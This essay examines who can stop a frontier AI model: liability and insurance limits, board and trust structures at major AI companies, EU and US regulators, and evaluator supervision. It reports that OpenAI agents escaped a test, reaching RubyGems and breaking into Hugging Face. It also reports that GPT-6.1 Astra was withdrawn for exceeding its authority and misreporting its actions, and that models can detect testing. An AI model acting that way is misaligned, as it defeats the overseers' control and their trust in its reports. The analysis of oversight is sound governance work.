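Farrar presents the agents that attacked Hugging Face as an early version of the wolf. They seem closer to a pit bull whose owner left the gate open, because OpenAI trained them, ran them and eventually stopped them. The comparison with dogs also supports Kajunju's point, since under an old common-law rule an owner became strictly liable once he knew his dog was dangerous, often from an earlier bite.

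### Losses larger than a company's assets

Liability influences a company only as far as the company can pay. Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets plans a test that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the developer can't lose more than $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million. It therefore has no financial incentive to buy a safeguard that costs $10 million and removes the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $50 million in expected damage.

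Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the limit is the same whether or not anyone has to prove fault. Compulsory insurance might, but only if the required cover is very large. If the law required $20 billion of cover, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $20 million for the test without the safeguard and much less with it, so the developer would save money by paying for the safeguard. With only $5 billion of cover, the premium would be about $5 million and the developer would still skip the safeguard. Even $20 billion of cover would leave victims of the worst accident with about $30 billion in unpaid losses.

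Insurers would also have to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause harm. They can price car insurance because there are millions of car accidents, but there has never been a $50 billion AI accident. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, and a flaw in one model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. The law firm Vorys already advises clients to look for gaps in their cyber, professional and directors' policies. If insurers refused to cover frontier models, compulsory insurance would effectively ban those models, and private insurers would be deciding which models the public may have.

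American law on nuclear power offers a compromise. Since 1957, it has required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their total liability. Operators now also share a fund that pays for damage beyond the insured amount, which gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the largest losses, and those are the losses that make liability for frontier AI hard to arrange.

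The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A developer would then pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could not afford. This works only if courts can estimate how close a small accident came to being a large one, and if small accidents happen before a catastrophe does.

The AI LEAD Act would shift some of the loss to customers. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer, such as a hospital, may be liable in its place, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The deployer could try to recover the money from the developer, but a bankrupt developer would have little left to pay. This would give hospitals a reason to choose suppliers that can pay their debts, but it could also leave a hospital paying for a flaw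 it had no way to find.

### Payment without blame

Strict liability and insurance can compensate victims even when there is a responsibility gap and nobody is at fault, so a payment is weak evidence that anyone did wrong. Companies often settle lawsuits without admitting fault, and a settlement can end the case before anyone has to explain a decision in court. Victims may then be paid without learning why the company acted as it did.

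Paying for a wrong can make it seem acceptable. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when some Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. The fine was small, and a ruinous one might have deterred them, but a rich AI company could likewise come to treat damages as the price of doing harm.

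Courts also award damages only after somebody has suffered harm. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but that effect is weakest for the largest disasters, because the company could never pay for them. Damages also can't undo some harms, such as deaths. To prevent an irreversible accident, somebody has to stop the project before it happens, and the right to sue afterwards doesn't give anyone the power to stop it.

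## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

A company's own managers and directors can stop a model before it hurts anyone. They can call off its training, keep staff from using it or cancel its release. The table shows who decides whether to release a model at five leading companies, who can overrule that decision and who can dismiss the directors.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule the decision | Who can dismiss the directors |
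|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by a staff safety group | The board and its safety committee | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for most seats, mainly the founders for the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Management and internal safety councils | The chief executive and board of Alphabet, its parent | Alphabet's stockholders, with about half the votes in the hands of two founders |
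| Meta | Senior managers | Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX's AI division | Managers | Elon Musk | Elon Musk |

Managers at all five companies can stop a model. The companies differ in whether anyone else can stop it when the managers want to continue. At four of the five, founders hold about half or more of the stockholders' votes.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

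OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, whereas Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies. The directors of an ordinary company are supposed to serve its stockholders. They can still hold back a dangerous product, but they have to justify the decision as good for stockholders, for example because it avoids a disaster that would hurt them too.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

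Delaware law doesn't rank these interests. A board can claim to have balanced them whether it releases a risky model to pay for safety research or holds the model back. Directors meet the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. The legal form therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety but rarely forces them to.

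Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Alone or together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An outsider injured by a model can't sue the directors for giving her interests too little weight. Anthropic's stock-market listing in 2026 made its directors' duty much easier to enforce, because 2% of an unlisted company worth $1 trillion would cost $20 billion. But investors may also use the right to sue to argue that the company gave up too much profit.

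### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation has owned about a quarter of the business, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

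On questions of safety and security, one condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It bars them from weighing stockholders' returns against that mission, a matter the law on public benefit corporations leaves open. The conditions also place the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation and let the committee block a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

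The committee is less independent than this suggests. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced in 2024 that the committee would have four members, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee by then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Under the 2025 conditions, Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The other three members sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so they might have to review a release they had already approved as directors.

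*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023. The chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and could override its advice, and the board could overrule him. The 2025 version kept this order of authority but, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, did not identify the group's members. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the members were senior enough to disagree with the chief executive.

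The committee's power is also clearest at release. The strongest measure the conditions mention is halting a release, and they are less explicit about training. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. Under its framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development too. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

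OpenAI can also change the rules that bind it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI was also adding monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%, so the revision wasn't simply a loosening. A committee that can veto a release depends on staff to tell it what the model can do. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

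### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, once. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The non-profit controlled the business, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

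OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the company couldn't operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Any future board that wants to stop a profitable model can expect similar pressure.

Still, the board was removing a person, not stopping a model. *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power* (2023) noted that people often suggested safety as the reason for the dismissal, though nobody had confirmed it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The old board also told employees very little about its reasons. Staff who won't accept the loss of a popular leader might accept a three-month delay to a model that failed a test, especially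 if the board published the test result.

The directors had also lacked information they would have needed to veto a release. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted against Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

In December 2023 OpenAI gave its board an explicit veto over safety decisions. This was an improvement because directors can now stop a model without dismissing the chief executive. It is unknown whether anyone has used the veto. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 if his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

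### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The Trust has five seats, and its trustees elect their own successors. The trustees can't stop a model themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors they appointed or replace them.

Shortly before the listing, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and a representative of the investors. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive could have broken the tie. The Trust could have gained a majority by filling its vacant seat.

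Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy governs decisions about particular models. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for further training or release. They had to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need their consent. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven co-founders, became the responsible scaling officer that year. As a founder, he is harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary employee, but he also has a large fortune tied to the company's success.

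In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its promise to stop training, even if rivals continued, should its safeguards fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a similar position in the registration statement, where Anthropic makes most of its plan to slow AI development depend on the rest of the industry. Anthropic's managers may still stop a model, but fewer rules now require them to.

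### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq within a month. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the shares on sale to the public can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many there are. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries the other 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use that share, its votes follow the public's. The share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

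This matters less for decisions about models than you might expect from the percentages, because stockholders vote on directors, not on models, and the Trust still elects most of the directors. If a majority of directors agreed, they could cancel a release or dismiss Dario Amodei over the founders' objections.

However, Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, who hold a special class of shares that votes on only a few matters. If this reading is right, the employees could help reverse a Trust decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave in 2023 before the board gave way.

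One argument for such a check is that trustees who choose their own successors would otherwise answer to almost nobody inside the company, and they could make bad decisions too. Employees also might not side with management. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that researchers and other staff who knew about unreleased models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

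Mowshowitz also describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to notice an executive who misleads the board, but to judge a disputed safety test they would probably need advice from an expert who does not report to the executives.

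Public shareholders can't outvote the founders. This limits how much new investors can pressure Anthropic to release a model early, although they can still sell their shares. It also means that investors worried about a dangerous model can't use their votes to stop it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, but Alphabet ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. Demis Hassabis runs the laboratory, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule him. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes that elect the board.

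DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger protection. The February 2025 version left approval of the company's response to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave several internal councils as examples. An outsider could not tell from this which council had to agree, or whether one council's refusal was enough to stop a model.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, appears stricter. It commits Meta to stop developing a model if its risk reaches a "critical" level and the company can't reduce it. But Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive, chairs the board and controls about 60% of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who tries to enforce that commitment.

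SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI said it planned to make particular people "risk owners" for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework also allowed for shutting down a system in an emergency. On paper, this comes closer to naming a responsible person than Google's list of councils does, but a risk owner at SpaceX works for Musk, who controls the company.

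A founder with a majority of the votes can quickly stop a model, and he is clearly responsible if he doesn't. In Naumov and Tao's terms, he is a dictator, so there is no responsibility gap. The drawback is that everyone else in the company can only try to persuade him.

### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it widely and instead gave access to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers, so that they could repair their systems first. It also committed $100 million to help them. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have demanded this, or prevented Anthropic from releasing the model widely.

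Anthropic had stopped a general release, but the model stayed in use. Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to it. A company that restricts a model but keeps running it still has to guard it, as Anthropic accepts. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Stopping at that stage protects the most people, because there is no finished model to steal or misuse.

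Five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within its authority and accurately reported what it had done.

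The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference and saw some users promise to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, considers the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt and finds signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI had also recently paused developing other models over similar concerns. However, it rejected only this version of Astra. It planned to keep building on the model underneath GPT-6.1, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

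These cases are good evidence that safety tests can change an expensive decision, but weak evidence about whether the formal checks work, because in each case the company's management apparently wanted to stop. Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor the directors elected by Anthropic's Trust are publicly known to have blocked a model against management's wishes. Jackson praises OpenAI's decision but thinks it is reckless to rely on companies to keep making such choices when they can earn so much from having the best model on the market.

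### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a standard for judging a company's claim that somebody can say no. A satisfactory answer must include four things:

- *A named owner*: a person with defined authority whom others can later ask why the decision was taken. A committee or a job title is not enough.
- *A date*: when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- *A number*: something outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions somebody challenged and how many changed as a result.
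- *A stop*: one that somebody has used, or tested in front of an independent observer. A company that has done neither can satisfy this part by admitting it.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 meets part of the standard, since it has a date and OpenAI did stop the release. Jain explained the cancellation in public, but it isn't clear whether she, Altman or the board's committee made the final decision. If OpenAI had released the model and it had caused harm, this uncertainty would have made it hard to know whom to question. OpenAI also gave its reasons for this decision without saying how many others there were, so outsiders can't tell whether its safety staff objected to one release that year or to ten.

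The safety committee has a named chair and a start date. But Kolter has refused to discuss its record, so there is no public count of its interventions and no confirmed case of it stopping a model. Confidentiality might be justified for the details of a dangerous model, but the number of interventions would reveal very little about any particular model.

The membership of Anthropic's Trust is better documented, since the public knows who the trustees are and roughly when each joined. The Trust has used its power to elect directors, but apparently not its power to remove them. The agreement that governs it wasn't public when loops examined the Trust in October, so it was hard to know how easily somebody could overturn the trustees' decisions.

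The number of releases a company has stopped can also be misleading. It may be zero because staff catch problems early or because nobody dares to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give most weight to decisions that changed after a challenge. Suppose staff challenged 12 of a company's 40 major decisions in a year, and managers then changed five of those 12. That would be better evidence of a working check than a single cancelled release, even if the company stopped no releases. Managers could inflate the figures by inviting trivial challenges, so someone outside the company would have to read a sample of them.

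Tests have a similar limit. A company could have its safety committee order a practice halt to a release and time how quickly the engineers obey. That would show whether the order reaches the right people, which would have been worth knowing at OpenAI before July 2026. But it wouldn't show whether a director would give the order with billions of dollars at stake and most of the staff opposed, as OpenAI's staff were in November 2023.

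Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. That is a reason to ask for evidence that such records prevent harm, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. They cite fifty older mechanisms, such as football referees and pilots' checklists, but concede that these are "principles, not proof". The demand for a tested stop needs less evidence, since hardly anyone would trust a fire alarm that had never been tested.

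### Would naming people make decisions worse?

One objection is that people who know they will be blamed make whichever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this danger and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. An executive whose name is on every release might likewise hold back a useful medical model, because the victims of a harmful release could identify her, while patients who died without the model would never know she had withheld it.

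The surgeon's example doesn't fit AI companies perfectly. A surgeon who turns away a patient usually loses little, but an executive who cancels a release may lose her job and cost the company a lot of money. Most of the pressure on her now favours release, so some fear of blame could make her decisions more balanced. The objection is stronger for products with large, well-tested benefits than for a frontier model whose makers can't yet explain its behaviour.

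Fear of blame can also produce paperwork instead of caution. A nervous manager might commission ten evaluations that are unlikely to find a problem, so that the file looks good if something goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome by asking whether the decision maker disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. This would protect someone who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. But someone can carefully document a reckless decision, so reviewers also need to judge whether the reasons were good.

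Scapegoating is the more serious danger, because a large company can easily find a junior manager to sign a form. She would then become the moral crumple zone that Elish described, taking the blame for a decision that others had in effect already made. The person who signs may also have had no part in the earlier choices about training and testing on which the release depends.

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the owner to be senior and the record to cover those earlier decisions. They would also keep objectors' names out of the public summary, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. These precautions help, though a company that keeps its own records could still choose whom to name. Its lawyers may also advise it to name nobody, since a clear record of who ignored a warning would help anyone suing the company.

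A company can reduce the risk of scapegoating by working out who had the power to decide before it names anyone responsible. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group warned against a release and the leadership went ahead, the company should record the name of the leader who rejected the warning, because the group's members had no power to enforce it.

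## Who outside the company can stop a model?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, each company's own managers made the decision. To overrule managers who want to release a model, an outsider needs the power to order a halt. Some outsiders can inspect a model or warn the public about it, but the company can still release the model after an evaluator publishes an alarming report. Others can fine the company, but a rich company may decide to pay the fine and release the model anyway.

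| Outsider | What it can inspect | What it can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Warn, if their agreement with the company allows it |
| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Request a restriction or recall, and fine a company that refuses |
| California and New York | The disclosures their laws require | Seek penalties for breaking the disclosure rules |
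| US and UK government testing institutes | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Advise and warn |
| China's internet regulator | AI services for the public in China | Suspend a service |
| A court | The evidence in a lawsuit | Order a halt, if the law supports one |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand a company's documents and access to its model. According to *Article 93*, a page of the Commission's official guide to the Act, the Commission "may request" that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also request safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary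 and appropriate".

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request. A company with €40 billion in sales would risk at most €1.2 billion, and it might earn more than that by keeping a popular model on the market. The two articles don't let the Commission itself switch off the model. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

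These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could even recall a model "in extreme cases". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

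In November the Commission used its power to ask questions, requesting more details from OpenAI and Anthropic, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed as a result. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission is not publicly known to have fined an AI developer under these rules or requested a recall.

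Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and it makes sense to ask questions before ordering a recall. But the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public store of software packages. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

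### Models that are still in testing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and it is unclear how far the EU's powers cover such a case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the AI Act is a product law, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers before then.

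Both may be right, because a company can have a duty to control risks during training even though nobody can withdraw a model that was never on the market. The power to request safeguards seems more useful here than the power to recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators might require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it has fixed a safety problem. Such a restriction might have prevented the July break-in, whereas a recall could not have. Pandit also pointed out that a company can answer a recall by saying it has shut down that model and now uses another.

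### The United States

American regulators have less power to stop a model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. The agreements were voluntary, and no statute lets the center block a release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of frontier models to disclose information about risks. Just Security points out that neither law lets regulators halt a release or demand particular safeguards. Under SB 53, a company that foresees a risk of a catastrophe causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage must report what it is doing about the risk, but it doesn't have to stop. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models, but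 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in committee, which Just Security attributes to partisanship, disputes over whether federal law should override state law, and fear of losing to China. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One continuing violation could therefore cost about $91 million a year, which a company spending billions on computing could afford. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, but its sponsors may do better in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI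 and data centres.

### Could the president slow AI under existing law?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in 2026 that the US government could already make companies slow frontier development "with essentially no further preparation". A reader of its blog replied that no existing law allows this.

The reader considered two statutes that a president might use to stop a model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict certain transactions in a declared emergency, but the Supreme Court had recently ruled, by six votes to three, that it doesn't authorise tariffs. The justices weighed against the government the fact that no earlier president had read the Act that way, and no president has used it to slow a technology either. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct how companies allocate materials and facilities. Congress wrote it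 to increase factory production, and the reader doubted that courts would let a president use it to restrict data centres.

The reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Others answered that Congress had passed emergency laws within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They added that the executive branch had already pressed AI companies this year without a statute.

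The sceptical reader seems right about the law but too pessimistic about the timing. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in 2023 when he ordered companies to report on their largest training runs, so there is a precedent for using it to demand information, though not to order a halt. (President Trump later rescinded Biden's order.) After a disaster, Congress might act much faster than the reader supposed, but by then the harm would have happened. A president could also tell companies to stop without a legal basis, but they could more easily refuse such an order or challenge it in court.

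### Britain and China

In 2023 the British government set up the first national institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute. It examines models before release if their developers agree. Its staff can recognise a dangerous model, but the institute has no legal power to block its release.

Unlike Britain, China requires providers to pass a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public, and its regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But these rules, in force since August 2023, are mostly about content, including political content, and they exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They wouldn't cover a Chinese company training a dangerous model for its own use.

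### Amodei's proposed agency

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an American regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that his company had earlier favoured transparency laws over stricter regulation of models because the form of the risks was unclear and a detailed law might have missed them. He thought that models such as Mythos had ended that uncertainty.

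Amodei's proposal would require outside tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A public agency or licensed private firms would do the testing, and the government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, since a government could use this power to punish a company it dislikes.

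He describes the standard in two ways. In one passage the government would block a model that does not "meet high standards of safety", and in another it would block one "determined" to present unacceptable risks. The difference matters when tests are inconclusive. Under the first version, the company has to show that its model is safe, as an aircraft maker does, and an inconclusive test keeps the model off the market. Under the second, the government has to show that the model is dangerous, so the company could release it after the same result.

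*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares several ways of governing AI and finds accountability strong at the Food and Drug Administration, which can recall medical devices and withdraw their authorisation. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, but most were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. An agency testing frontier models would likely get inconclusive results, because these models can sometimes tell they are being tested. The argument for making the company prove safety is therefore stronger for frontier models than for most products, though that requirement would also keep some harmless models off the market.

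The proposal also mainly covers releases. It would not have let an agency stop the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. An April article in Just Security favours a similar power to pause releases and counts leaving training and testing alone as an advantage. That position was easier to defend in April than after July. But the article also mentions licensing the largest training runs, which would let a regulator intervene earlier.

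### Evaluators and supervisors

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but argue that it lacks three things a bank supervisor has.

The first safeguard is independent pay for evaluators. A company that pays its evaluators can stop paying them when it dislikes their findings. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the laboratories pay into a common fund managed by an independent body.

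Evaluators also need a set procedure for escalating concerns, so everyone knows what happens if the company ignores them. A bank supervisor starts with a question and can then issue a warning and, after that, an order. Under the proposal for AI, a concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

Finally, the supervisor needs the power to stop certain activities. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short public list of these: training runs above a certain size, the release of models above a certain capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. They say no laboratory has yet described anyone outside the company who can stop anything.

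Access alone may not be enough if the company can limit it. After the July break-in, OpenAI limited the period that METR and Redwood Research examined. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog said that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then narrow the evaluators' access when an audit might delay training. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter, so a bank can't withdraw their access.

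A contract could supply some of this before any law does. In the nineteenth century, before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks agreed to let their clearing house examine members and expel those that failed. But a laboratory that would lose years of work by stopping might leave the agreement or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract binds only those willing to be bound, and that lasting supervision needs a law.

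A law is not enough either. The FAA, which Amodei offers as a model for AI regulation, had legal authority over the Boeing 737 MAX but let Boeing do much of the checking itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator that relies on AI companies to test their own models could repeat the mistake.

### The failure of Credit Suisse

Bank supervisors have all three things that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, and they still fail. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. In March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend and its rival UBS took it over. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor has to use the powers it has.

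But there was good reason to hesitate, because taking away a large bank's licence can start the panic that the supervisor is trying to prevent and harm customers who did nothing wrong. A regulator that wanted to recall a widely used AI model would have a similar problem. Hospitals and banks might depend on the model by then, and a recall could do so much harm that the regulator would struggle to justify it.

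This is an argument for stopping models early. Delaying a training run costs the developer money, but no hospital is relying on the model yet. It is also an argument for giving supervisors smaller powers they can use often, such as limiting what an agent may connect to, so that they don't have to choose between a warning letter and a recall. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also make the supervisor record its reasons each time it decides *not* to act. FINMA's experience supports that, because a supervisor that keeps postponing a hard decision would have to explain each delay.

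### Time to build and time to check

A supervisor also needs enough time to understand a model before the company builds the next one. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every laboratory to publish two numbers for each new generation of model. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review defined in advance.

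Suppose a company builds a new model every four months, and one outside team needs six months to check each one. After two years, the company has built six models and the team has checked three. Later models may share an earlier model's flaws, or be trained using that model, before anyone outside the company has found the flaws. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog *review debt*.

Under this proposal, each laboratory would announce in advance what it must finish before it takes the next step, such as completing certain tests or investigating every serious incident. If it went ahead without finishing it, outsiders could see that it had broken its own rule. The proposal doesn't require checking to always be faster than building. A long checking time isn't dangerous in itself, because the company could hire a second team, and a quick review can be a poor one.

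A company could manipulate both numbers, for example by starting to count the building time late or by asking for an easy review. Under the proposal, the supervisor would eventually measure both times. Until then, each company would measure its own and publish its definitions, which is a weaker check but needs nobody's permission. The figures would be most useful when tracked over time. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs of the agents' escape in May and the audit that explained them. If that interval grew while the time between models shrank, a regulator would have a reason to step in before an accident.

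### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

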